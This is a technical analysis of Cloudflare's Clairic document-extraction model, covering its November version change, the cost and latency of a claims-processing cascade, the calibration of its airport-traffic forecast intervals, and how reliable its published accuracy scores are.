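Since the November redesign, Clairic has generated ordinary fields, such as invoice numbers, one token at a time. The preview worked in one pass and generated no tokens, as Pogorelec, Steyer and 杨 correctly reported in October. That description is now out of date for ordinary fields, but it may still fit the heads for calculations, estimates and forecasts.

Programs call Clairic on Workers AI by the name `@cf/cloudflare/clairic`. In November, Cloudflare replaced the model behind that name, so developers got the new version automatically. An unchanged program could therefore start to return different values for the same invoice.

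Most of the differences should be improvements, but they can still make existing settings unreliable. Suppose a company found in October that delivery dates with a confidence above 0.8 were right often enough to accept without a check. That threshold was based on the preview's answers. The new model may be right more often or less often at 0.8, so the company has to check a new batch of answers. Thresholds on p_null and any temperature that a developer has fitted to the scores need to be checked again too.

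The developer can keep this manageable by running a set of about fifty documents with known answers every week and looking into any change. Storing the extraction date with each record also helps, because if the new version misreads a certain supplier's invoices, the company knows which records to redo.

Anyone who needs the model to stay the same can download the November weights and run them privately. The file's listed architecture is a standard Qwen one, and Local Model Watch found its name in the lists of models that two popular programs, vLLM and llama.cpp, support. Matching names doesn't show that either program fills the slots in parallel or uses the additional heads, so a developer should compare the local answers with those from Workers AI before switching.

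## The damaged-product claim test: time and cost

Cloudflare timed the October preview of Clairic on a customer's claim for a damaged product. In the cascade, Clairic extracted the facts, Clef chose between a refund and a repair, and GLM-5.3 wrote the reply. In the all-GLM pipeline, GLM-5.3 did all three. Pogorelec reports these results:

| | Cascade | All-GLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and decision | 0.68 s (0.46 + 0.22) | 38 s |
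| Reply | 18.6 s | about 23.7 s |
| Total time | 19.3 s | 61.7 s |
| Cost per million claims | $6,032 | $11,740 |

The 23.7 seconds is what remains of the total after subtracting 38. Cloudflare's two headline figures follow from the totals:

time saved = (61.7 − 19.3) / 61.7 = 69%

cost saved = (11,740 − 6,032) / 11,740 = 49%

Cloudflare probably ran the all-GLM pipeline three times, since Pogorelec lists three repair estimates from it. All the runs seem to have used the same claim, so the figures describe one job. A longer claim or a shorter reply would change both percentages.

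### Where the time went

Clairic and Clef did in 0.68 seconds what took GLM-5.3 about 38 seconds, so they were 56 times as fast. The whole cascade was only 3.2 times as fast as the all-GLM pipeline because GLM-5.3 still wrote the reply one token at a time, which took up 96% of the cascade's time. If Cloudflare made Clairic twice as fast, the customer would get the reply 0.23 seconds sooner.

Many extraction jobs don't need a reply. For example, an accounting program that reads invoices needs only the values. Without the reply, the comparison is 0.68 seconds against 38 seconds, or 98% less time.

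GLM-5.3 wrote the reply in both pipelines, but it seems to have taken about 5 seconds longer in the all-GLM one. If extraction and the decision had taken no time, the all-GLM pipeline would have dropped from 61.7 seconds to 23.7, which is 2.6 times as fast. The cascade's speedup was larger than that, so some of it must come from the reply. GLM-5.3 may have written a longer letter in the all-GLM pipeline, or the server may have been busier. Passing results from one step to the next could also account for some of the difference.

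It isn't clear that Clairic saved those 5 seconds. If the reply took 18.6 seconds in both pipelines, the totals would be 19.3 and 56.6 seconds, a saving of 66%. If it took 23.7 seconds in both, the saving would still be about 60%.

The total also doesn't show when each result becomes available. A shop's program can issue a refund as soon as it has the decision, which takes 0.68 seconds in the cascade and 38 seconds in the all-GLM pipeline. A customer in a live chat would notice a 38-second wait before the reply starts, but someone who emailed the claim wouldn't notice either delay.

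### Where the money went

The cascade saved $5,708 per million claims, or just under 0.6 cents per claim. A shop with 1,000 claims a day would save about $2,080 a year. A single $700 refund approved by mistake would cancel the saving on about 123,000 claims, so a small difference in accuracy between the two pipelines would matter far more than the difference in price.

Pogorelec gives only the total costs, but the prices allow a rough breakdown. Per million input tokens, the preview cost $0.10 and GLM-5.3 costs $1.40, and Cloudflare charges $0.24 for Clef. Only GLM-5.3 has a charge for output, at $4.40. If each model in the cascade read the whole claim once, the $6,032 would divide as follows:

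| Tokens in the claim and instructions | Clairic and Clef | Input to GLM-5.3 | Left for GLM-5.3's output | Output tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $340 | $1,400 | $4,292 | 975 |
| 2,000 | $680 | $2,800 | $2,552 | 580 |
| 3,000 | $1,020 | $4,200 | $812 | 185 |

Clef's time of 220 milliseconds fits a claim in this range. After a speed-up in October, Cloudflare measured Clef's median time as 152 milliseconds on inputs of about 800 tokens and 305 milliseconds on inputs of about 3,400 tokens. This is only a rough check, because a single request can easily be slower than the median.

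In every row, the reply accounts for 83% to 94% of the cascade's cost. Clairic itself costs $100 to $300 per million claims. For routine refunds, a shop could remove nearly all of the remaining time and cost by using a standard letter and having ordinary code fill in the name, amount and date.

The all-GLM pipeline may also have cost more than necessary. Cloudflare charges $0.26 instead of $1.40 per million tokens for cached input, which is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse. If the pipeline sent each 1,000-token claim to GLM-5.3 three times, once for each step, at full price, the input would cost $4,200 per million claims. Using the cached price for the second and third readings would reduce that to $1,920, and the pipeline's total from $11,740 to $9,460. The cascade's saving would then be 36%.

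Cloudflare may already have included this discount in its figure. A developer could also avoid the repeated readings by asking GLM-5.3 for the facts, the decision and the reply in a single request.

### The facts, the decision and the repair estimate

According to Pogorelec, both pipelines got the facts and the decision right in each run that Cloudflare reported. So the cascade was faster on this claim without making more mistakes. But a pipeline that failed half the time would pass three runs in a row one time in eight. Repeating the same claim also can't show how either pipeline handles a customer who mentions two orders or leaves out the delivery date.

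Clairic's repair estimate held steady, while GLM-5.3 gave $250, $250 and $220 for the same claim. If a shop repaired products when the estimate was below $240 and refunded the rest, GLM-5.3's figures would lead to two refunds and one repair. In Cloudflare's test, the decision was still right each time.

GLM-5.3 varies because an LLM normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a different word early in its reasoning can lead to a different amount. The October preview wrote no tokens, so it made no such random choices. Developers can reduce an LLM's variation, and two of the options Cloudflare lists for GLM-5.3 help with this. A sampling temperature of zero normally makes the model take the most probable token every time, and a seed makes the service try to repeat the same random choices.

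A steady estimate can still be wrong. A model that returned $250 for every damaged washing machine would be steady, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish a cracked door from a burnt-out motor. Only the eventual repair bills could show whether Clairic's figure or GLM-5.3's was closer. Some variation can be informative, because three answers ranging from $220 to $250 show that the evidence doesn't settle the cost. Clairic expresses this uncertainty in its 80% interval, so a program doesn't need to query it three times.

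Cloudflare also tried Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, and Qwen, each as the LLM for the whole job. Neither could derive the repair cost, which is the best evidence that the task needed a strong model.

### Whether GLM-5.3 is a fair comparison

There are some good reasons to use GLM-5.3 as the baseline. Developers often give a whole job to one capable model because this is simpler than connecting three. GLM-5.3 also wrote the reply in both pipelines, so the comparison mostly depends on the steps that Cloudflare wanted to replace. If Gemma 4 and Qwen couldn't work out the repair cost, their lower prices wouldn't help a shop that needs that figure.

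But GLM-5.3 is an odd choice for a short support claim. Z.ai, a Chinese company, built it for long programming jobs in which the model uses tools, rather than for single-turn chat, as Cloudflare explains. It is also a reasoning model, so it may write far more tokens than the answer needs.

How much GLM-5.3 reasoned therefore matters, but Pogorelec doesn't give the setting. The older GLM-5.2 has the same base model and price. Cloudflare offers it with three reasoning levels, "none", "high" and "max", and the default is "max". If GLM-5.3 has the same default and Cloudflare didn't change it, the all-GLM pipeline ran at the highest reasoning level.

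GLM-5.3 took 38 seconds to return a few facts and a choice between two options, but no more than about 24 seconds to write a whole letter. The facts and the choice would fit in far fewer words than the letter, so GLM-5.3 probably wrote a good deal of reasoning first. Server delays could also explain part of the time.

The cost limits how long that reasoning can have been. At $4.40 per million output tokens, $11,740 buys at most 2,668 tokens per claim, even if the input were free. GLM-5.3 may have written many hundreds of tokens of reasoning per claim, but not tens of thousands.

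#### The same test without reasoning

The breakdown of the cascade's cost gives a rough idea of how fast GLM-5.3 writes. It wrote about 52 tokens per second if it produced 975 tokens in the 18.6 seconds of the reply, or about 10 per second if it produced only 185. At those speeds, it would take between 2 and 10 seconds, instead of 38, to answer the extraction and decision steps directly with 100 tokens of JSON and no reasoning. With an 18.6-second reply, the all-GLM pipeline would then take between 20.5 and 28.7 seconds.

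The cascade would then save between 6% and 33%, well below 69%. Including the time to read the claim and start each request would raise these figures a little. But much of the 69% saving could still come from switching off reasoning, which a developer can do without Clairic.

Cloudflare's comparison is fair only if GLM-5.3 can't find the right repair cost without reasoning, because only then were the 38 seconds necessary. The failures of Gemma 4 and Qwen make this plausible, though they would be stronger evidence if those models had been allowed to reason. Pogorelec doesn't say which versions Cloudflare used or how it set them up.

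A developer could also choose a faster LLM. Zyte, a web-scraping company, ran GLM-5.2 and four other models on four tasks. GLM-5.2 generated 4,585 reasoning tokens and took 176 seconds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna generated 1,781 and took 29 seconds. Both passed three of the four tasks, at a cost of about 4.5 cents each. Zyte also found that models at every price did well at extraction. Its tasks differed from Cloudflare's damaged-product claim, and GLM-5.3 has had more training than GLM-5.2. But the sixfold gap in speed between two LLMs with the same score shows how much the choice of baseline can affect a result like Cloudflare's.

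GLM-5.3 Flash would be an obvious model to try. According to Cloudflare, it is cheaper than GLM-5.2 and was the first GLM model on Workers AI to accept images. GLM-5.3 probably accepts only text, so Cloudflare's test claim was probably text too. A shop using GLM-5.3 would need another model to process any photographs of the damage that customers send, while Clairic can process them directly.

A more informative test would change one part of the pipeline at a time. Cloudflare replaced GLM-5.3 in both extraction and the decision, so the result doesn't show how much Clairic and Clef each contributed. Replacing only Clairic with a small LLM, with Clef and the reply unchanged, would show how much of the saving depends on Clairic. The repair cost could be scored separately, since a small LLM that gets it wrong may still copy the order number and delivery date correctly.

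### The price of extraction

Cloudflare ran the claim test at the preview price of $0.10 per million input tokens. From 1 December 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Clairic appears to cost $0.24, the same price Cloudflare charges for Clef, a model of the same size. LLM Reference's catalogue *Cloudflare Workers AI Models* still listed Clairic at $0.10 on 13 November, five days before the new model came out.

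The increase adds $140 per million 1,000-token claims. The cascade's cost would rise from $6,032 to $6,172, and its saving would fall from 49% to 47%. This would make little difference to a shop that writes a reply to every claim.

The increase matters more to a company that only extracts values, because its bill becomes 2.4 times as large. It now has more reason to consider a small LLM. The table below uses the prices that LLM Reference lists for three small LLMs on Workers AI, with Gemma 4's taken from LLM Reference's *Cloudflare Workers AI*. It assumes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens of JSON per document, with no reasoning:

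| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | $0.051 | $0.335 | $85 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | $0.06 | $0.40 | $100 |
| Clairic, October preview | $0.10 | free | $100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.10 | $0.30 | $130 |
| Clairic, 27 billion parameters | $0.24 | free | $240 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1,840 |

The new Clairic still costs 87% less than GLM-5.3 in this example. But all three small LLMs cost less than the new Clairic, and one costs about a third as much. The preview's price was close to the small LLMs' prices.

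Clairic's free output becomes an advantage when the answers are long. With 1,000 input tokens per document, Gemma 4 costs as much as the new Clairic once it writes about 470 tokens. An invoice with forty rows could easily need that many, and so could a short piece of reasoning before the answer. Gemma 4 is cheaper for extracting three or four fields.

Price is therefore a reason to choose Clairic over GLM-5.3, but not over a small LLM. A company would need another reason to choose it over one, such as better accuracy, or the confidence scores and p_null. Those could easily be worth the extra $110 per million documents that Clairic costs over Gemma 4. If a person's check costs $1, avoiding 110 unnecessary checks per million documents would cover the extra cost.

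### Response times of the November models

For text, Cloudflare's later median response times are 155 milliseconds for Clairic-flash and 358 for Clairic. For images, they are 305 and 453 milliseconds. The text figures are close to the 140 and 420 milliseconds that the assumed chip in the earlier example would take.

The new Clairic took a median of 358 milliseconds per request, compared with 460 milliseconds for the preview in the claim test. The preview's time comes from a single claim and the median covers other requests, so the difference doesn't establish that the model itself got faster. A speedup would be surprising, because the new model is three times the size and writes its answers token by token. The claim may have been longer than a typical request, or Cloudflare may have improved the way it runs the model.

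Replacing the preview with Clairic-flash in the claims cascade would save only about 0.3 seconds out of 19.3. But processing 10,000 photographed receipts one after another would take about 76 minutes with Clairic and 51 with Clairic-flash. Sending several requests at once would shorten both times.

A median also doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are, which matters if a customer is waiting. Clef, which is the same size as Clairic, gives an idea of the spread. Cloudflare reports that on inputs of about 800 tokens, half of Clef's responses arrive within 152 milliseconds, but one in twenty takes longer than 351 milliseconds. Its median rises to 1.6 seconds for inputs of about 16,000 tokens. Clairic also has to read the whole input, so a long contract will probably take it well over a second.

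Request limits can matter more than response time. Cloudflare allows each account 20 requests per minute to each of the most demanding models it hosts, or 50 with prepaid credits. If GLM-5.3 is one of them, as its similar access rules suggest, an all-GLM pipeline that makes three requests per claim could handle only six or seven claims per minute under the lower limit. The cascade makes one GLM-5.3 request per claim, so it could handle 20. With the cascade, a shop would clear a large backlog about three times as fast, even if GLM-5.3 did no reasoning.

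### Running the weights privately

Anyone with the right hardware can avoid Cloudflare's prices and limits by running the published weights. The 27-billion-parameter model needs an 80-gigabyte chip because it stores each parameter in two bytes. Local Model Watch estimates that it needs 62 gigabytes, which is the size of the file plus 20% for the software's working memory. Handling long documents or many requests at once takes more working memory.

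By the same rule, Clairic-flash should need about 20 gigabytes, since it has a third as many parameters. It might fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, which is much easier to buy than a data-centre chip.

Compression could let the larger model run on such a card too. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to about 13 gigabytes. Local Model Watch lists other models with the same Qwen base that need only 24 gigabytes of memory, and one heavily compressed model that needs 8. For Clairic, it lists only the full-size version. Compression rounds the model's numbers and can make its answers less accurate, so a company should compare a compressed Clairic with the original on its own invoices before using it.

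The software may be a bigger obstacle than the memory. On 1 December, MLX, which runs models on Apple's computers, didn't yet list Clairic's architecture. If vLLM or llama.cpp can't fill the slots in parallel, the model may lose much of its speed even on a good chip.

A private copy of Clairic saves money only if it processes enough documents. Suppose a company rents an 80-gigabyte chip for $2 an hour, or $48 a day. At $0.24 per million input tokens, $48 would pay Cloudflare to process 200,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. For the chip to be cheaper, the company would have to process more than that every day, or over two documents per second around the clock. Most companies have far fewer invoices than that, so a better reason to run Clairic privately is to keep documents confidential.

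## The airport forecast test and the reliability of the intervals

Cloudflare also tested whether the October preview could forecast. On 21 days in a row, it asked Clairic how many people would pass through US airport security checkpoints the next day. Unlike the repair estimate in the claim test, these answers could be checked against actual figures. Pogorelec reports that the forecasts were off by 3.3% on average and that 17 of the 21 actual counts fell inside Clairic's 80% intervals. Three of the four counts that fell outside were from the Columbus Day weekend in October.

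The travel site Johnny Jet (2026) counted more than 204 million passengers over 79 days last summer, or about 2.58 million a day. At that level, a 3.3% error is about 85,000 passengers a day.

### Quantiles, intervals and calibration

The 80% interval runs from the 10th quantile, which the count should fall below one day in ten, to the 90th. In September 2022, Aerology's *Checking-in on early fall TSA throughput*, an air-travel newsletter, forecast 2.283 million passengers for a Thursday, with a 38% chance of a count between 2.22 and 2.34 million. That range extends half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) to each side, so one standard deviation is about 120,000 passengers. An 80% interval has to be wider. If the possible counts follow a bell curve, it extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, from about 2.13 to 2.44 million.

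An interval's width can't be judged from a single day, because even a good 80% interval should miss one day in five. Coverage is the share of counts that fall inside their intervals over many days, and a model's 80% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 80%. Over 21 days, calibrated intervals would contain 16.8 counts on average, so 17 is as close as Clairic could get.

### How little 21 days can establish

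A perfectly calibrated model would score exactly 17 only 22% of the time, and any score from 15 to 19 would be unremarkable. Worse models can also reach 17 by luck. If Clairic's intervals really covered only 65% of counts, it would score 17 or more about 9% of the time, and if they covered 70%, it would do so 20% of the time.

The 95% confidence range for the true coverage is roughly 58% to 95%. The test therefore rules out intervals that miss half the time, but it can't distinguish a well-calibrated model from a rather overconfident one. Measuring coverage to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 days.

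These calculations assume that the daily results are independent, but three of the four misses came on one weekend. Outside that weekend, about 94% of the counts fell inside the interval, whether we count the weekend as three, four or five days. The intervals may have been too wide on ordinary days and too narrow over the holiday, with the errors cancelling out in the total. There are too few days to be sure, but a company planning for a holiday shouldn't rely on the 80% figure.

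As Pogorelec notes, the airport counts alone gave Clairic no information about the coming holiday. Holidays can have a large effect on these counts. On Presidents' Day in 2025, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) counted 2.72 million passengers, compared with 2.32 million the Monday before, according to its daily record, *passenger volumes*. The day after the holiday was 28% busier than the previous Tuesday. A developer could add a holiday calendar and last year's holiday counts to the state, but would need to test whether Clairic uses them well.

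Coverage also doesn't measure whether an interval is narrow enough to be useful. A model that always answered "between zero and ten million" would cover every count. Pogorelec doesn't give the widths of Clairic's intervals, but if the errors follow a bell curve, an average miss of 3.3% means an 80% interval should extend about 5.3% to each side of the forecast, or from 2.44 to 2.72 million on a typical summer day.

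The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, measures width and misses together. For an 80% interval, it is

score = width + 10 × distance by which the count falls outside

and lower is better. Suppose one model forecasts 2.4 to 2.6 million and another 2.3 to 2.7 million. In millions, their scores are 0.2 and 0.4 if the count is 2.55 million. If it is 2.65 million, the narrow interval scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7, while the wide one still scores 0.4. A model gets the best average score by giving the 10th and 90th quantiles that it really believes, so it gains nothing from exaggerating or hiding its uncertainty. Cloudflare could have computed this score from the same 21 forecasts.

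### Simple rules that come close to 3.3%

Clairic's forecasts missed by an average of 3.3%, but it is hard to say how much skill that shows without a simple baseline for comparison. Airport traffic follows a strong weekly pattern. In 2025, an average of 2.73 million people passed through airports on Sundays and 2.16 million on Tuesdays, according to AAA Northeast, a motoring and travel club. Repeating the count from the same weekday a week earlier would therefore give a decent forecast.

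Pogorelec reports no baseline for the test days. TSA's counts from early 2025 give an idea of what simple rules can do. The table below applies three of them to two 21-day periods, one that includes Presidents' Day and one with no federal holiday:

| Forecast for the next day | Average miss, 1–21 February | Average miss, 14 March–3 April |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the day before | 15.6% | 9.9% |
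| Count from the same weekday a week earlier | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, adjusted for the latest weekly change | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The third rule needs one extra multiplication. If Thursday was 2% busier than the Thursday before, the rule forecasts this Friday's count by adding 2% to last Friday's.

Clairic's 3.3% is better than the plain weekly rule's result in either period, so it probably did more than copy last week's number. But the adjusted rule, which takes one line in a spreadsheet, did slightly better than 3.3% in the period without a holiday. Clairic's test included a holiday weekend, so 5.3% may be the fairer comparison. February was also demanding, though, because traffic was rising quickly after the January lull.

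Aerology's forecast suggests a similar level of difficulty. Its standard deviation of about 5% implies that it would miss by about 4% on average, although the 5% is the newsletter's own estimate of its uncertainty for one day in 2022, not a measured error.

The comparison can't show whether Clairic beats a simple rule, because the dates differ. Running the same rules on the 21 test days, using only the counts available when Clairic made each forecast, would show this for those days. TSA updates its figures from Monday to Friday, so someone forecasting Monday's traffic on a Sunday wouldn't yet have Friday's or Saturday's count. The adjusted rule in the table assumes the previous day's count is known, which makes its task a little easier than a live forecast.

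### Cloudflare's cautions and the research on language models

Cloudflare itself warns that Clairic's intervals can be too narrow on unfamiliar data and that its forecasts can't replace those of a time-series model trained on the data. 杨 also describes the forecasting as fairly basic. A company that needs a daily passenger forecast has years of counts to train on, so Clairic would be an odd choice. Its advantage is that it can make a rough forecast from a short series in an email or report, without any training.

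C3 AI's *CHARM* (2026) is a specialised model for forecasting series it hasn't seen before. It can read up to 8,192 past values, or 22 years of daily counts, and returns a full set of quantiles. Even so, according to its documentation, its calibration may drift on data of an unfamiliar scale.

LLMs tend to give intervals that are much too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90% interval. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, gave intervals that contained it 61.5% of the time.

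Coverage was lowest for large numbers. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The airport counts are in the millions, but Clairic had earlier counts to indicate the right scale, so its task was much easier than answering a question without past values. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, so the models available now may do better still.

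The gap can be even larger on other tasks. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked models questions that call for a rough calculation, and the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models behave as if they consider only the middle of the range of possible values. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2's 95% intervals contained the true value just 20% of the time. Asking for more reasoning made the models' intervals wider, but it didn't significantly improve coverage across all the models.

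These LLMs wrote their intervals as text, whereas Clairic returns quantiles directly, and Cloudflare could train it to get them right. The LLMs' percentages therefore don't apply to Clairic. But they are a good reason to take Cloudflare's first warning seriously, especially for a value such as a repair cost, where the state may contain no earlier figures. The 17 hits also came from the October preview, which Cloudflare has since replaced.

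### Checking and widening the intervals

A developer can measure coverage by collecting cases where the true figure is now known and counting how many of those figures fall inside Clairic's intervals. If too few do, the developer can use conformal prediction to calculate from the same cases how much to widen the next interval.

Suppose a repair shop has Clairic's 80% intervals for nine finished repairs, along with the final bills. Each repair gets a score, which is the distance from the bill to the nearer end of the interval. The score is positive if the bill is outside the interval and negative if it is inside:

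| Clairic's interval | Final bill | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $180–$330 | $250 | −70 |
| $120–$200 | $150 | −30 |
| $60–$110 | $85 | −25 |
| $220–$320 | $240 | −20 |
| $200–$300 | $290 | −10 |
| $100–$170 | $95 | 5 |
| $90–$150 | $165 | 15 |
| $150–$240 | $262 | 22 |
| $300–$450 | $490 | 40 |

Only five of the nine bills fall inside, so the intervals look too narrow. To find the correction, the shop adds one to the number of cases, multiplies by 0.8 and rounds up if necessary. Here that gives (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 22, so the shop widens every new interval by $22 at each end. If Clairic returns $180 to $330 for the next repair, the shop uses $158 to $352.

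This works because the next repair's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the other nine. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being 22 or lower, in which case the bill falls inside the widened interval. This is true however Clairic produced its intervals and whether or not the costs follow a bell curve. If the original intervals are too wide, the correction is negative and narrows them.

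Adding the same $22 to every interval makes little sense if some repairs cost $50 and others $5,000. The shop can instead divide each score by the width of its interval and widen new intervals in proportion. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used a scaled version of the method, which brought coverage close to the intended 95% for most of the models. Epstein and colleagues used a conformal method to raise coverage from 65% to the intended 99%. The average interval score also improved by 54%, so the wider intervals were more useful overall despite being less precise.

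Nine cases are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a reliable correction. The 80% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine repairs the shop might have collected, and the coverage from one set can easily be 10 points higher or lower. With fifty cases, coverage will usually be within about 6 points of 80%.

#### When the past is a poor guide

The method also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, its intervals can be unreliable, as TSA's 2025 counts show. From 29 January to 8 February, the count from the same weekday a week earlier was a very good forecast. Conformal prediction on those eleven days gives an 80% interval of 3.2% above and below the forecast. Over the next thirteen days, which included Presidents' Day, only one count fell inside that interval.

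Calibrating Clairic on ordinary days would not fix its problem on Columbus Day. A developer can calibrate holidays separately, but an 80% interval requires at least four past holiday forecasts with known results, and preferably many more. For ordinary days, the developer can replace the oldest cases with recent ones so that the correction follows gradual changes in traffic.

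## How accurate the extraction is

Cloudflare's model card, the page of documentation that comes with the November weights, gives accuracy scores from four of the company's own tests. Local Model Watch reproduces them. The number after each test is how many answers Cloudflare checked:

| Test | October preview | Clairic | Clairic-flash | D1.2 with OCR | ScaleDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh text fields (336) | 295 (87.8%) | 335 (99.7%) | 328 (97.6%) | 304 (90.5%) | 259 (77.1%) |
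| Mixed inputs (226) | 207 (91.6%) | 221 (97.8%) | 213 (94.2%) | 116 (51.3%) | 156 (69.0%) |
| Tracked customer assertions (1,263) | 1,033 (81.8%) | 1,263 (100%) | 1,263 (100%) | 973 (77.0%) | 653 (51.7%) |
| Synthetic receipts (576) | 369 (64.1%) | 576 (100%) | 576 (100%) | 397 (68.9%) | 280 (48.6%) |

An assertion is a statement that must be true of the output, such as "the order number is 4471". D1.2 and ScaleDown are competing systems. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of text into plain text.

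The two November models have the highest scores in every row. The preview was much less accurate than its correct answers in the claim test might suggest. It got only 64% of the receipt fields right and scored below D1.2 with OCR on both the receipts and the fresh text. Companies that gave up on Clairic after trying it in October have good reason to try it again.

Clairic-flash is the same size as the preview but made 8 mistakes on fresh text, down from 41, and none on receipts, down from 207. On mixed inputs, mistakes fell only from 19 to 13, which could easily be due to chance.

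The table doesn't include a general LLM, even though Cloudflare offers Clairic as a replacement for one. A score for Qwen3.8-27B, the model Cloudflare built Clairic from, would be especially useful. If Qwen with constrained decoding also got 99% of the fresh text fields right, Cloudflare's training would have added little accuracy, and the reasons to use Clairic would be its speed and extras such as p_null.

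### The two rival systems

Judging by the name and release date, "D1.2" is almost certainly d1.2, which Liquid AI released on 16 November, two days before the new Clairic. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) describes a decision model that can also read text, a number or a date from an invoice. The model returns the characters that the value came from, or "not found" if the invoice doesn't contain the value, much as Clairic returns offsets or null.

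Liquid AI reports that d1.2 reads 96% of values on receipts correctly, far above the 69% in Cloudflare's test. Liquid AI used real receipts from two public collections, CORD and SROIE, while Cloudflare generated its own. Liquid AI kept its test receipts out of training, but it may have trained d1.2 on others from the same collections, which have similar layouts. If so, the 96% may overstate d1.2's accuracy in the same way that Cloudflare's 100% overstates Clairic's.

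The OCR may also have held D1.2 back. Cloudflare probably ran text recognition on each image and gave D1.2 the text, although D1.2 accepts images. Plain text can lose the layout of a receipt, making it unclear which price belongs to which item. Every character the OCR software misread would also count against D1.2, so the 69% is a score for the two programs together. Cloudflare may have had a good reason to use text, since character positions exist only in text.

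D1.2 did worst on mixed inputs, at 51%. This may be because Liquid AI's list of new answer types has nothing like Clairic's objects or computed values. If the test asked for these, D1.2 would have failed however well it can read. Liquid AI also sells a more accurate version, d1.2-ultra, which got 98% on its receipts. D1.2-ultra costs $0.042 per million input tokens, less than a fifth of the new Clairic's price, and d1.2 costs $0.02.

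Cloudflare most likely tested the Extract model from a company called ScaleDown. ModelIndex.ai's *Extract API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the release date as 13 October and the price as $0.04 per million input tokens, with free output. Developers describe the fields they want in plain English and can send text, images or files.

Cloudflare's table lists no OCR for ScaleDown, so Cloudflare presumably sent it the images directly. The receipt test included both text and images. If the two were equally common, ScaleDown's 49% is about what a system would score by getting nearly all the text receipts right and none of the images. That would suggest a fault in how ScaleDown handled images, or in how Cloudflare sent them, more than poor extraction in general.

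So neither score is a good guide to how the rival would perform if someone who wanted it to do well had set it up. A company choosing between the three should test them all on its own documents.

### Why two models got perfect scores

Clairic-flash got 97.6% of the fresh text fields right. At that rate, it should have failed about 30 of the 1,263 customer assertions, but it failed none. The customer cases don't seem to be easier than the fresh text, since the preview scored 82% on them and 88% on the fresh text.

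Cloudflare more likely used the customer cases while developing the new models. "Tracked" suggests a regression test, a fixed set of cases that developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. A team normally fixes the failures in such a set before a release. The customer feedback behind the redesign supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because technews doesn't mention these particular cases.

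If the explanation is right, the perfect score is good news for the customers whose cases are in the set but provides little evidence of accuracy on anyone else's documents. The improvement over the preview would also look larger than it was, because customers are more likely to send in a request that failed than one that worked, so the set would overrepresent the preview's mistakes.

The synthetic receipts have a similar problem. A program presumably made them by filling in templates with chosen values, which is an easy way to get receipts with known answers. If Cloudflare used the same program to make training data, the models had already been trained on those templates. Generated images are also usually easier to read than a photograph of a worn, faded receipt. But part of the jump from 64% to 100% probably reflects a real improvement, because the redesigned models write their answers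 and can transcribe text from an image.

The fresh text fields are the best evidence in the table. The name suggests Cloudflare collected or wrote them after training, in which case the models couldn't have been fitted to them. The mixed inputs are useful too, since even the larger Clairic got some of them wrong.

### How much 336 fields can show

The 336 fresh text fields come from 96 requests, an average of 3.5 fields per request. Fields in the same request depend on the same text, so one confusing email can cause several mistakes. The 336 fields therefore carry less information than the same number from separate emails would.

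Statisticians estimate how much less with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of fields, m is the number per request and r is the correlation between results in the same request. If r is 0, the fields are independent. If r is 1, the fields in a request are always all right or all wrong. With an r of 0.5, the 336 fields are worth

336 / (1 + 2.5 × 0.5) = 149

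independent ones. The mixed-input test had 226 fields in only 36 requests, and by the same formula they are worth about 62.

Clairic made one mistake on the fresh text and Clairic-flash made eight. How those mistakes were spread across requests affects the choice between the two models. Clairic-flash is probably less accurate if its eight mistakes came from eight different requests, but the gap could be luck if they came from two unusually difficult ones.

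Clairic made one mistake across the 96 requests, so it got 95 of them (99%) completely right. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 94% to nearly 100%. On the 36 requests with mixed inputs, Clairic made five mistakes. Those could all be in one request or spread over as many as five, so it got between 31 and 35 requests completely right. Clairic-flash made 13 mistakes on mixed inputs and may have got as few as 23 requests completely right.

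Even with a perfect score, a model's true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. For 1,263 independent assertions, that limit would be 0.24%. But these assertions came from 139 "request shapes", about nine per shape. If the assertions within a shape always passed or failed together, the limit would be 2.2%.

Cloudflare says the results are its own measurements and should serve as "directional guidance", according to Local Model Watch. Both November models are better than the preview at reading text, by too wide a margin to be luck, but a company shouldn't expect 99.7% of its own fields to be right.

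### From fields to whole documents

A company usually needs every field on an invoice to be right. If a model gets each of ten fields right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right only 82% of the time. That figure would be 80% if no invoice had more than one mistake, and 98% if all the mistakes fell on the same 2% of invoices.

The same calculation can be applied to Cloudflare's scores. For a document with ten fields and independent errors, the model would get everything right this often:

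| Model | At its fresh-text accuracy | At its mixed-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| October preview | 27% | 42% |
| Clairic | 97% | 80% |
| Clairic-flash | 79% | 55% |

On fresh text, the accuracy of Clairic and Clairic-flash differs by 2 percentage points per field but 18 points per document. Long tables are harder still. An invoice with 40 rows, each with a description, a quantity and a price, has 120 values. Even if Clairic got each value right 99.7% of the time, it would get the whole table right only 70% of the time.

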